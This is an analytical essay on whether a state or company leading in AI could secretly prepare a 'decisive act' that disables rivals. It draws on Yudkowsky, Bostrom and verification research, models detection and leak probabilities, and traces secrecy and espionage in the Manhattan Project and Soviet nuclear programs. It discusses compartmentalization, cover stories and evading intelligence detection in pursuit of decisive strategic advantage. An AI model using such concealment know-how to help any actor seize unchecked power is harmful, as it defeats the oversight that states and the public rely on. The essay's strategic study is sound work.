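# Concealing preparations for a decisive AI-enabled act from rival states and intelligence services

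## What would have to be hidden, and from whom

A decisive act is a single move, made with the help of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI), that ends rivals' ability to build dangerous AI or to resist. The idea comes from people who worry that once the first such AI exists, others will build their own within months or years, and some of them will be reckless or hostile. The leader, meaning the state or company that is ahead and considering a decisive act, might use its system once to stop everyone else. Whether this could work depends partly on what the AI can do. It also depends on whether anyone can prepare something so large and so threatening without the targets finding out in time. That question is older than AI, and there is a good deal of history on it.

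The best-known version of the idea is the "pivotal act" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. His argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about time. AI chips are everywhere, researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, and so, he estimates, five more actors will be able to destroy the world about two years after the first one can. If the first holds back, a less careful developer catches up. Somebody therefore has to act while only one or a few have such AI, and do something strong enough that nobody else can build a dangerous system afterwards. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which AI runs. He says that he does not advocate this. He offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required, and he chose it because all the pivotal acts he knows of lie outside what people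 can respectably propose. (Andrew Critch, in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, objects to anyone's intending such an act at all.)

Hardly anyone describes a concrete act that they would endorse, so nobody can draw up an exact list of the preparations. Anyone studying concealment has to reason instead from the kinds of things that most candidate acts would need.

A second term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks whether one AI project could pull far enough ahead to gain one. He defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A decisive act is a use of this advantage, and a state can have the advantage without using it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. It may have held a decisive military advantage,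 or been able to get one, but it did not use it. Some people, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, argued for launching or threatening a first strike.

It is unclear how real that advantage was. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant thought the early bombs might have been enough to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and recovered, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. A leader in AI would face the same uncertainty with less evidence to judge by. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will give a military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons.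 But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, lists keeping a lead in AI and turning it into a decisive advantage as separate difficulties for an American national AI project. Much of the preparation belongs to the second task.

### What has to be ready

Any candidate act needs computing power. Training and running the most capable systems takes many thousands of specialized chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, at about 130 megawatts. Purchases would also have to be hidden, including those of the many other specialized components in a data center, which come from many suppliers.

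It is harder to say whether the leader would need factories, because that depends on the act. A cyberattack on rival data centers might require none. If the act needed large numbers of drones, robots or missile defenses, the leader would need plants, materials and time. Yudkowsky's example is an extreme case, in which an AI builds tiny machines that do the rest, and a leader with that technology could skip most of ordinary industry.

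The researchers and engineers who build the system, the contractors who build its facilities, and the officials who approve the money would all have to know something about the project. Bostrom points out that AI might shrink this group, since a system made of perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. As a last preparation, a state about to disarm its rivals would presumably order its own military to get ready for retaliation, and those orders would reach units and commanders who had never heard of the AI project.

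Each of these activities leaves signatures, which are physical or commercial traces such as heat, power use or orders for parts. A signature becomes an indicator when an intelligence service treats it as evidence of a particular preparation. A service may detect a signature without making that connection, so the leader could conceal the purpose of an activity without hiding the activity itself.

### Five things that can be secret

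A rival can be unaware of a program's existence, scale, capability, purpose or date. Scale is how many chips, people and dollars go into the program. Capability is what the resulting AI can do, which may differ greatly between two clusters of the same size. Purpose is whether the leader intends a decisive act or only a better product or an ordinary military edge. Date is when the leader would act.

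Knowing that a program exists and how large it is is little help in learning the other three. An analyst who has photographs of a data center, a fair estimate of its power supply and the name of the company that runs it can say roughly how much computing goes on inside. But she can't tell whether last month's model was a modest improvement or one that could break into her own country's networks, and she knows even less about what the other country's president means to do with it. A famous company at a known site may hold the most important secrets without being a covert project, since that term covers AI programs whose existence or scale is hidden from rival states.

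A leader in AI has a ready-made cover for secret preparations, because the same equipment has many innocent uses that could explain what rivals see. Analysts disagree about how good this cover is. The forum comment *An ASI project would be highly distinguishable from civilian AI applications* disputes the claim in its own title. It predicts a smooth progression from economically useful AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), with a state project producing things for the economy and the military along the way. The Manhattan Project produced nothing like this while it was under way. If the prediction is right, a rival would find commercial products everywhere and could infer little about purpose from them. A project that withdrew its best systems from the market would look different, though the withdrawal might itself become an indicator.

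Spies may also fail to discover the purpose and date of the act because the government has not yet decided them. A government can build the largest AI program it can afford without having decided what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage, and a spy in the cabinet room would then truthfully report that there is no plan. The decision might come weeks before the act, whereas computing power takes years to build and leaves traces throughout.

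### Who would be looking

The preparations would have to be hidden from rival states and their intelligence services and, if the leader is a company, from its own government. Bostrom expects governments to want to nationalize any project on their territory that they think is close to a breakthrough. He also thinks a powerful state might go after a foreign project by espionage, theft, bribery or force, or destroy it if the host country could not deter the attack. Employees are a concern too, because some of those preparing the act may be among the people it would alarm most.

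In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that whether states would notice depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took years or decades, news would have plenty of time to get out. If it took months or a few years, a small group of insiders might keep it secret, as in a military research program, although agencies that already took the prospect seriously would probably be watching the most promising private projects. If it took days or hours, outsiders would have little chance to respond once it began and would need to have intervened beforehand.

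He also thought that following the leading project would be much easier than stopping all such work everywhere, because it meant watching only a few well-funded organizations. Talented researchers leave trails of papers, conference talks and correspondence. But a project designed to be secret from the start could hide behind an ordinary software company, and only a careful reading of its code would expose it. That takes skilled people, and no agency has many of them. He did not rule out a total intelligence failure either, since breakthroughs are hard to forecast, bureaucracies can be rigid, the subject might become politically toxic, and leaders can ignore a correct warning.

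Two of Bostrom's premises are out of date. He wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes close American monitoring of China's AI progress for several years, probably since about 2015, and assumes that China does the same. Bostrom also thought AI research was hard to monitor because it required only a personal computer, which was true of much of the field then but is not true of frontier work now. MIRI's team judges that rivals' visibility into one another's projects is likely high as long as training needs thousands of advanced chips, though they add that this could change. These changes make a project's existence and scale harder to hide than Bostrom supposed, but they do much less to expose its capability and purpose, so his worry about the software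 company with a secret still applies there.

### How a rival finds out

*What is Intelligence?*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the six disciplines into which the American intelligence community sorts its sources: signals, imagery, measurement and signature, human, open-source and geospatial. A simpler division into five is enough here.

Human sources include recruited spies, defectors, careless talkers and whistleblowers. They offer the best chance of learning a project's purpose, because a plan exists in people's heads and conversations before it exists anywhere else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that people inside a secret AI project may share the outside world's fear of what they are building, which would give them a reason to speak up. Interception and hacking, the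 second method, can reach documents and the systems themselves. The likely targets are AI developers, data centers and chip producers.

Satellites and aircraft supply pictures, including infrared ones that show heat. These are good for showing that a site exists and how big it is, but such methods have trouble showing even basic facts about what it is for. According to the work on verification mechanisms, techniques for finding underground construction may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from any other underground building. Trade and financial records provide some of the missing information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that data center suppliers' documents could help reveal a hidden site, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that financial intelligence could detect chip rentals or hiring. Open sources are those anyone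 can read, such as news reports, job advertisements and a builder's social media posts.

Most of this literature is about policing a treaty, where researchers can assume inspectors, declared sites and some cooperation. A rival service facing a leader that plans a decisive act would have none of these. Of the methods in this literature, only those just described would work without the leader's consent.

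### How small chances add up

A channel that usually fails can still be dangerous to a secret if there are several like it and they keep trying. Suppose that a rival has four independent channels, and that each has a 15% chance per year of exposing a covert project. One channel misses it for a year with probability 0.85. All four miss it with probability 0.85 to the fourth power, about 52%. Over two years there are eight chances to be caught, and the project stays hidden with probability 0.85 to the eighth power, about 27%. More generally, if the yearly chances are p₁ to pₙ and the project must last T years,

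P(hidden) = [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)]ᵀ

With the numbers above, the chance that the secret survives falls to 50% after roughly thirteen months. Two years is a reasonable period to test, given Yudkowsky's guess about how soon others would follow and Bostrom's finding that the lag in strategically important technology races was typically a few months to a few years.

The 15% is an illustrative figure that nobody has measured. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says it is hard to estimate from public information how well intelligence agencies could find hidden data centers by combining all their methods. The calculation also assumes that the channels are independent, and the answer is sensitive to that assumption. The table keeps every channel at an average of 15% a year and changes only the relationship between channels.

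| How the four channels relate | Hidden after one year | Hidden after two years |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed or fail together in a given year | 85% | 72% |
| Security is good (5% per channel) or poor (25%), equally likely, for the whole period | 57% | 38% |
| Independent | 52% | 27% |
| No two ever succeed in the same year | 40% | 16% |

Channels tend to fail together when their failures share a cause. Very strict security hampers both spies and hackers, and an agency convinced that a rival is years behind will misread photographs as well as intercepts. Four channels are then worth little more than one. The bottom row applies when each method works best where the others are weak. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) recommends layers of detection so that one compensates for the weaknesses of another. Channels can also help each other directly. A satellite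 operator may use a rumor too vague to prove anything to decide where to point the camera, which raises the 15% itself.

The yearly chance need not be constant either. According to the same paper, an underwater data center is much more likely to be discovered during construction or maintenance than during quiet operation, and the pattern is probably similar on land. More importantly, each of the five secrets has its own set of chances. If every channel had a 15% yearly chance of revealing that a program exists but only a 3% chance of revealing its purpose, the program's existence would have a 27% chance of staying secret for two years, and its purpose a 78% chance. The formula also counts a secret as lost once someone has the evidence, although analysts still have to understand it and leaders still have to believe them.

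A rival that believes another state may attempt a decisive act has three broad responses. It can accelerate its own AI program, harden itself so that the act would fail, or strike. A strike is preventive if it targets a threat that may mature later, and preemptive if the attacker believes the other side is about to move. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the belief that superintelligence confers a decisive military advantage would make a state race to build it, and also makes great power conflict more likely. Some strategists hope to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

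## The Manhattan Project: hidden from Germany and Japan, known to the Soviet Union

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the closest thing to a precedent for preparing a decisive act in secret. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an American government history, the project's leaders wanted to keep the Axis powers ignorant, avoid spurring on Germany's own bomb program, and use the weapon with as much surprise as possible. They achieved that surprise, but they failed to hide the bomb from their ally the Soviet Union, which had heard about the idea before the project formally existed.

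### Keeping a secret among half a million people

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) worked out the size of the workforce from a once-secret personnel report. The project was mostly discussion and paperwork in late 1942, but by June 1944 it had 125,310 people at work. That figure understates how many people could have talked, because turnover was high. Construction at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost about 20% of its workers every month. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or about one American in 250. The project cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the country spent on the war.

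Most of these people didn't know what they were making. The Army, which ran the project under General Leslie Groves, relied above all on giving each worker only the information needed for the job. Engineers also broke up plant blueprints so that no one reader could learn much about the whole. Suppliers had to manufacture an item in one place and assemble it in another. When the plants were ready to start, their managers split the orders for raw materials among several firms, so that nobody could easily work out the use from the quantity any one firm supplied.

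The government also hid the budget and told very few members of Congress. Harry Truman did not know about the bomb until he became president. The government built closed towns for the workers and their families and left the towns off maps, though Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* reports that Oak Ridge in Tennessee had 75,000 inhabitants and Hanford 50,000 by the end of the war.

Newspapers were a harder problem. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the colonel in charge of Hanford promised the papers there early word of the story in exchange for their silence until it broke. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors everywhere not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, atomic fission or anything equivalent. The request itself probably alerted many editors to the existence of some kind of atomic work. John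 Raper, a columnist for *The Cleveland Press*, still wrote about Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, after coming across it. A year and a half before Hiroshima, he published its location, the name of its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, and a hint that people there were working on explosives.

Smaller leaks were frequent. From September 1943 until the end of the war, the project's agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, about two a day. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) describes an unusual case from 1943, in which several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in a little uranium 235 with the greater power of God. Agents traced the theme to a pamphlet from a Bible college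 in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

Security officers assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would sooner or later learn that the program existed, so they concentrated on hiding the scientific ideas, the industrial techniques and the military purpose. Security also came second to speed. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist causes for years, and an investigator thought he might still have ties to the party, but Groves considered him essential and cleared him in July 1943. Groves later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount." Scientists complained that compartments slowed the work. Leo Szilard, one of the first to conceive of a chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier if people in different compartments had been able to combine what they knew. Oppenheimer won an exception at Los Alamos, where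 the leading scientists met weekly to discuss problems freely. Soviet intelligence got its best material from the same laboratory, though a physicist working on the bomb's design would have had plenty to pass on without the meetings.

### How Moscow learned

The Soviet Union first learned of the Allied work on a bomb from spies in Britain. In 1941 a British committee known as MAUD reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. An informant in the civil service told the Soviets within days of Britain's decision to begin research, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, dates the first report to September 1941. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to Lord Hankey, a British official privy to some of the discussions of the MAUD report. Cairncross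 denied this in 1993. Donald Maclean, another of the spies later called the Cambridge Five, sent a similar warning at about the same time. The US Army set up its Manhattan district almost a year later.

The Soviet Union could find the second clue in open scientific journals, without a spy. In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States proposed that scientists stop publishing on uranium fission. Their American colleagues refused at first, but most agreed after war broke out in Europe, and from April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded them to hold back papers on sensitive subjects. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly stopped appearing, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him.

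Flyorov's reasoning applies to any field that suddenly stops publishing. Fission was the most exciting subject in physics, and news of its discovery in Berlin had quickly spread around the world. If nothing secret were going on, papers should have kept coming. War might have drawn some physicists into other work, but it could hardly explain why an entire subject vanished from the journals of two countries at once. The silence was therefore much more likely if those countries had a weapons program than if they had none. It didn't show how far the work had got or which method the Americans favored, but it was evidence that a program existed and, given the subject, of its purpose. The scientists had created that evidence by obeying the rules of secrecy.

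Soviet intelligence gave the bomb the codename ENORMOZ and pressed its American stations for sources. Many early attempts failed. In February 1943 American agents found that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco through local Communists. The laboratory dismissed them, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings. In April 1944 the FBI uncovered Arthur Adams, a Soviet engineer who had already obtained a good deal of technical material from the project's Chicago laboratory. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy*, FBI agents followed Adams closely, but he escaped to the Soviet Union, and prosecutors never indicted his source, Clarence Hiskey, for espionage.

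The sources whom nobody caught did much more damage:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and Communist, offered his services in late 1941 and passed on British atomic research. In 1944 he came to Los Alamos with the British mission and joined its Theoretical Division. His most valuable material described the design of Fat Man, a plutonium bomb that worked by implosion, meaning that explosives squeezed its core. He gave sketches of it to a courier, Harry Gold, and the National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery of Los Alamos secrets to June 1945.
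- Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered in November 1944. He supplied less than Fuchs did, also on implosion, but it allowed Moscow to check one man's account against the other's.
- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, spent a few weeks at Oak Ridge in the summer of 1944 before moving to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion. He soon began sending information through his wife Ruth to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who gave it to Soviet intelligence.
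- George Koval, born in Iowa, was an agent of Soviet military intelligence whom the US Army unwittingly drafted. He worked at Oak Ridge from 1944 and in 1945 at Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bomb's initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. He reported on production at these sites. Hardly anyone had heard of him until Vladimir Putin honored him in 2007, and historians still disagree about what his reports were worth.

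There were other sources. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret papers about the project at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried off. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was. Most of the known sources acted from conviction and approached the Soviets themselves. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none of them knew that the other two were spying.

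Groves's security forces opened mail and tapped telephones, but they caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?*. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet wartime cables in the Venona project. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) reports that historians did not confirm a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, until September 2019. So in 1945 Groves could cite the broken spy rings in Berkeley and Chicago as evidence that his system worked, while spies were passing the bomb's design to Moscow. A leader preparing a decisive act would have the same difficulty, because the number of spies caught does not show how many were missed.

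### Why Germany and Japan heard only rumors

Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but American authorities caught most of its agents quickly, and none of them got inside the project. Japan also failed to infiltrate it. Physicists in both countries heard rumors, and the Germans suspected that Britain, the United States, or both were working on a bomb.

Soviet intelligence had two advantages that German intelligence lacked. First, thousands of educated Americans, including some physicists, belonged to the Communist Party or sympathized with it, and the Soviets could tell them that Washington was withholding help from an ally. Few people with access to atomic secrets wanted to help Hitler, and many of the scientists had fled from him. Second, as an ally, the Soviet Union had a large official staff in the United States, which gave its intelligence officers cover.

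Germany also had less reason to look. By the end of 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* explains, and they never turned their research into an industrial program. People who think a thing can't be done will not search hard for someone else doing it. When rumors did arrive, they met disbelief. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German effort, told fellow prisoners in 1945 that a foreign ministry official had asked him, about a year earlier, about a supposed American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. Heisenberg said he had replied, with complete conviction, that it wasn't possible. (In a later version he had replied that it was, perhaps to save face.)

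It is hard to say how much credit American secrecy deserves for all this. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found almost nothing published on the question, and he warns that Germany could have known about the project even though it built no bomb. German officials may have known something but not believed it, or not shared it with the right people. Signs of the project were visible at the University of Chicago. Abe Krash, who edited the student newspaper there, recalled that intelligence officers reprimanded him for a harmless profile of the physicist Arthur Compton, while anyone who had lunch in the university's dining hall could see Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard there.

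### From knowing to having a bomb

On July 24, 1945, eight days after the first nuclear test, Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, whose spies had been reporting on the project for years, showed little interest. He did not make a Soviet bomb a top state priority until after Hiroshima. Doing so during the war would have meant taking people and materials from the army. On August 20, nearly four years after the first report from London, he placed the work under a special committee headed by Lavrenty Beria, the chief of the secret police, and gave it first claim on whatever it needed.

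The Soviet project eventually employed about 600,000 people, according to estimates that Wellerstein cites. It tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, using a design nearly identical to that of the bomb the Americans tested in 1945. American officials, scientists and intelligence analysts had mostly agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The U.S. government had correctly concluded in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war, but it had worse sources on the Soviet program. Neither the American nor the British secret service had an agent in Moscow during the war, and the forecasters did not know that the Soviets already had the design.

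Even so, spying explains only part of the error. Drawing on several historians, OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. A delay of that length would have moved the test to between August 1950 and February 1951, still about two years or more before the date the Americans had forecast. Stolen designs helped the Soviets avoid some failed approaches, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors and plants, and the Americans underestimated how fast they could do it.

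### A formula for leaks

All this raises the question of how much the size of a project matters. David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a formula. He wanted to show that enormous conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would have come apart long ago. Let N be the number of people who know the secret, and p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. Small chances add up here as they do across a rival's channels of detection, so the chance that at least one person does so in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this quantity as the yearly rate of fatal leaks. The probability that the secret has failed by year t is then

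L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ])

This holds only if N stays constant. Grimes at first used the same equation for groups that shrink as members die, and as a result his curves showed the chance of exposure falling with time, which makes no sense for a secret that stays exposed once it is out. In his *Correction* (2016) he adds up the changing rate over the whole period:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁽ˢ⁾] ds)

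To find p, Grimes took three scandals, assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least 50% by the time each one came out, and solved for p. The National Security Agency's (NSA) PRISM surveillance program, with 30,000 people over six years, gives 4.09 leaks per million people per year. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years. A scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people over six years, gives 245. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to conspirators, and used it again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

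The table shows the formula's results for a secret that has to last three years, roughly the length of the Manhattan Project up to Hiroshima. The last row uses the corrected equation and assumes the workforce grew evenly for 22 months and then stayed at its peak.

| People who know the secret | Exposed within three years, lowest leak rate | Exposed within three years, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
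| 3,000 throughout | 4% | 79% |
| 125,310 throughout | 70% | 95% |
| Rising to 125,310, then level | 58% | 95% |

Size matters greatly at the lowest leak rate, but at the highest even a project of 3,000 people is at serious risk of exposure. The chance of exposure stops at 95% for both large workforces because the formula caps the yearly rate at one fatal leak, however many people are involved. If everyone leaked independently, the chance of keeping the secret would be (1 − p)ᴺᵗ, and a constant workforce of 125,310 at the lowest rate would have a 79% chance of exposure instead of 70%.

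The Manhattan Project belongs nearer the top row than the bottom one, because Grimes counts only people with adequate knowledge of the secret towards N. Most workers at Oak Ridge had no such knowledge. Los Alamos, where people did know, employed a couple of thousand at most on Wellerstein's reading of the figures. On this model, compartments let a project run a workforce of 125,000 with the leak risk of a few thousand.

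The leak rate is much shakier. Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that it is based on only three cases, which have little in common and all came to light. Nobody can count the secrets that people have kept, so a rate taken only from exposed ones will probably be too high. But Grimes also counted the entire NSA staff as knowing about PRISM, which makes the rate too low. He admits both problems and thinks his figure is an underestimate on balance, but he cannot measure either bias.

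A more serious problem for a covert project is that Grimes's formula covers only exposure to the public. By that standard, the Manhattan Project kept its secret well. Raper's article named Los Alamos in print but did no visible harm, and most Americans first heard of the bomb when their government announced it. The leaks that mattered went to a foreign intelligence service, which had every reason to keep them secret. In Grimes's cases, insiders exposed what they thought was wrongdoing and had to do so publicly to stop it, whereas Fuchs and Hall needed to keep their disclosures secret. The formula also leaves out discovery by outsiders such as Flyorov.

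For a crude estimate, suppose that 2,000 people worked at Los Alamos for two years, or 4,000 person-years. Four known spies among them is one per thousand person-years, about 240 times Grimes's lowest rate and four times his highest. If the true workforce was twice as large, the rate is still double his highest. Los Alamos is a single, extreme case, since it held the most valuable secret of the war and Soviet intelligence had unusually many sympathizers. But at one spy per thousand person-years, even a team of 300 would have only about a 55% chance of going two years without a spy.

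### What carries over to an AI project

Flyorov's inference also applies to AI, but missing researchers would reveal more than missing papers. AI companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons, so one more unpublished paper reveals little. Leading AI researchers know one another, as the fission physicists did, and would notice if several dozen colleagues left their jobs, stopped attending conferences and became vague about what they were doing.

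Compartments should work at least as well as they did in 1943. The people who pour concrete or replace broken chips in a data center don't need to know what the system is for, and fewer people may need to know than at Los Alamos. But much of the rest of Groves's method depended on the war. Workers kept quiet largely out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, and editors accepted censorship for similar reasons. A government preparing a decisive act in peacetime could not count on the same cooperation from workers or editors, and leaving a town off the map would do little to hide it from satellites.

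A rival could also use a stolen AI system sooner than the Soviet Union could use the stolen bomb design. In 1945 the Soviets knew how to build the bomb but still needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to do it. A rival that stole a finished AI system could run it as soon as it had enough suitable chips, and a large AI power would already have many of them.

The largest difference may be how seriously rivals take the warning. The first reports about uranium reached a Soviet government that was fighting for survival and had little reason to believe in a weapon nobody had seen. Foreign intelligence services already watch the AI industry, and major governments don't need a demonstration like Hiroshima to convince them that AI matters. A rival might still doubt that a decisive act was close, as Heisenberg doubted the threat to Dresden, but a leader could hardly count on four years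 between the first report and an all-out response.

The United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, and Japan had heard only rumors of it beforehand. The Soviet Union knew far more but had no reason to interfere, since the weapon was meant for a common enemy. A decisive act in AI, by contrast, would be aimed at the rivals most likely to have spies inside the project.

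## How Soviet uranium plants were found and Soviet biological weapons were missed

After 1945 the Soviet Union had its own bomb program to hide, and it could use methods unavailable to General Groves. It built ten closed cities for the work and left them off the maps. Prisoners did much of the construction, and the authorities then sent them to remote camps in Vorkuta to finish their sentences. Workers called uranium "lead", "tar" or "bismuth". But according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet center for producing bomb material. In the 1970s the Soviet Union also built up a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of employees, and Western governments did not learn its size until one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

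Soviet planners thought about signatures from the start. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, urged that the first plutonium plant go beside a lake, because cooling towers would give off clouds of steam, especially in winter. The lake site avoided the steam clouds, but no choice of site could remove the main signature of the uranium plants, their electricity use.

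### Why enrichment takes so much power

A uranium bomb typically uses uranium that is about 90% uranium-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7%, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. The large American and Soviet plants of the 1950s used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter, so they move faster and hit the holes more often, which leaves the gas on the far side slightly richer in uranium-235.

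The gain is tiny. The two molecules weigh 349 and 352 units, and their average speed varies with the inverse square root of their weight, so even a perfect barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by only

√(352 ÷ 349) ≈ 1.0043

In natural uranium that ratio is about 1 to 140. At 90% enrichment it is 9 to 1, roughly 1,250 times higher, and multiplying by 1.0043 takes about 1,700 passes to reach it. Real plants need more, because their barriers are imperfect and much of the gas has to be recycled. The gas also loses pressure at every barrier, so compressors must run day and night to restore it. Doubling the output of a given design takes twice the machinery and twice the power. An analyst who knew how much electricity a plant used could therefore start to estimate how much bomb material it produced.

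### A photograph of a control room

That number was hard to get because Soviet censors treated the region's power supply as secret, and the only serious studies of the whole network in American hands were two 1944 reports that German intelligence had prepared for its general staff. The CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that in 1949 an American analyst talked an Air Force officer into proposing that a B-25 bomber fly from Iran across the Urals and ditch beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused.

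The breakthrough came from a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a popular magazine. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how his CIA colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's electricity supply for the Boston Edison Company, showed it to him in August 1958. The photograph was of the Urals grid's control room in Sverdlovsk, which had a wall diagram of the region's power plants, substations and transmission lines. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the picture. Reeves had never seen a Russian control room and didn't know what the symbols meant.

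The first panel he identified was an unusually long one. He recognized the way its transmission lines joined from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal, and this identified it as a hydroelectric station near Perm with 24 small generators. The Soviet press had reported that two high-voltage lines ran from that station to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, so he could follow them across the board to the next panel, and from there to others. If the dots on a panel stood for generators, two plants that a British delegation had visited in 1957 should have had five and eight dots, and they did.

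The rest took about five months. Reeves used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and perhaps 25 local photographs. Cameras on balloons that had drifted over the Urals also showed traces of power lines cut through the forest. The technical press described one line as running from Nizhnyaya Tura, in the north, to Sverdlovsk, and a book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave its length as 102 miles. When Reeves measured that distance along the railroad, it ended well short of Sverdlovsk, at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium plant.

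In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 megawatts of electric power, plus or minus 15%, about half of what the American installation at Oak Ridge consumed. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30%, for the plutonium site at Kyshtym, and up to 100 megawatts for an unidentified atomic complex near Nizhnyaya Tura. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites (clouds covered Kyshtym). Detailed study of the pictures showed that his figure for Verkh Neyvinsk was only about 10% too high.

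### What the megawatts left out

The U-2 flight let analysts check their estimate of the power going into the plant, but not how much enriched uranium came out, because output also depended on the plant's efficiency. Bukharin reports that in 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate power figures but were still very uncertain about efficiency, and therefore about production. An analyst who knows a plant's power to within 15% but its efficiency only to within a factor of two can still misjudge its output by about a factor of two.

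The Soviets then moved from diffusion to the gas centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it and needs only a small fraction of the electricity. A pilot centrifuge plant opened in 1957 at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk. It was already running while Reeves was working out the site's power supply, and a full industrial plant was operating there by 1964. In July 1964, American analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because they could see how large the Soviet diffusion complex was.

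The Soviets were careful to protect this secret. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on their centrifuges, went home and patented a design that the Soviets considered their own. According to the chief Soviet designer, officials decided not to protest because that would have revealed their interest in the method.

The CIA in the 1960s may also have been unaware of the institutes and factories in Moscow and other cities that worked on the non-nuclear parts of warheads, since those buildings had no distinctive signature. Analysts had an approximate power figure for Nizhnyaya Tura and then photographs, but they only learned later that workers there assembled and stored warheads. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* describes a search of aerial photographs for new industries that would explain the large power supply in one part of the Urals. The search "proved fruitless",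 though clouds hid some of the ground.

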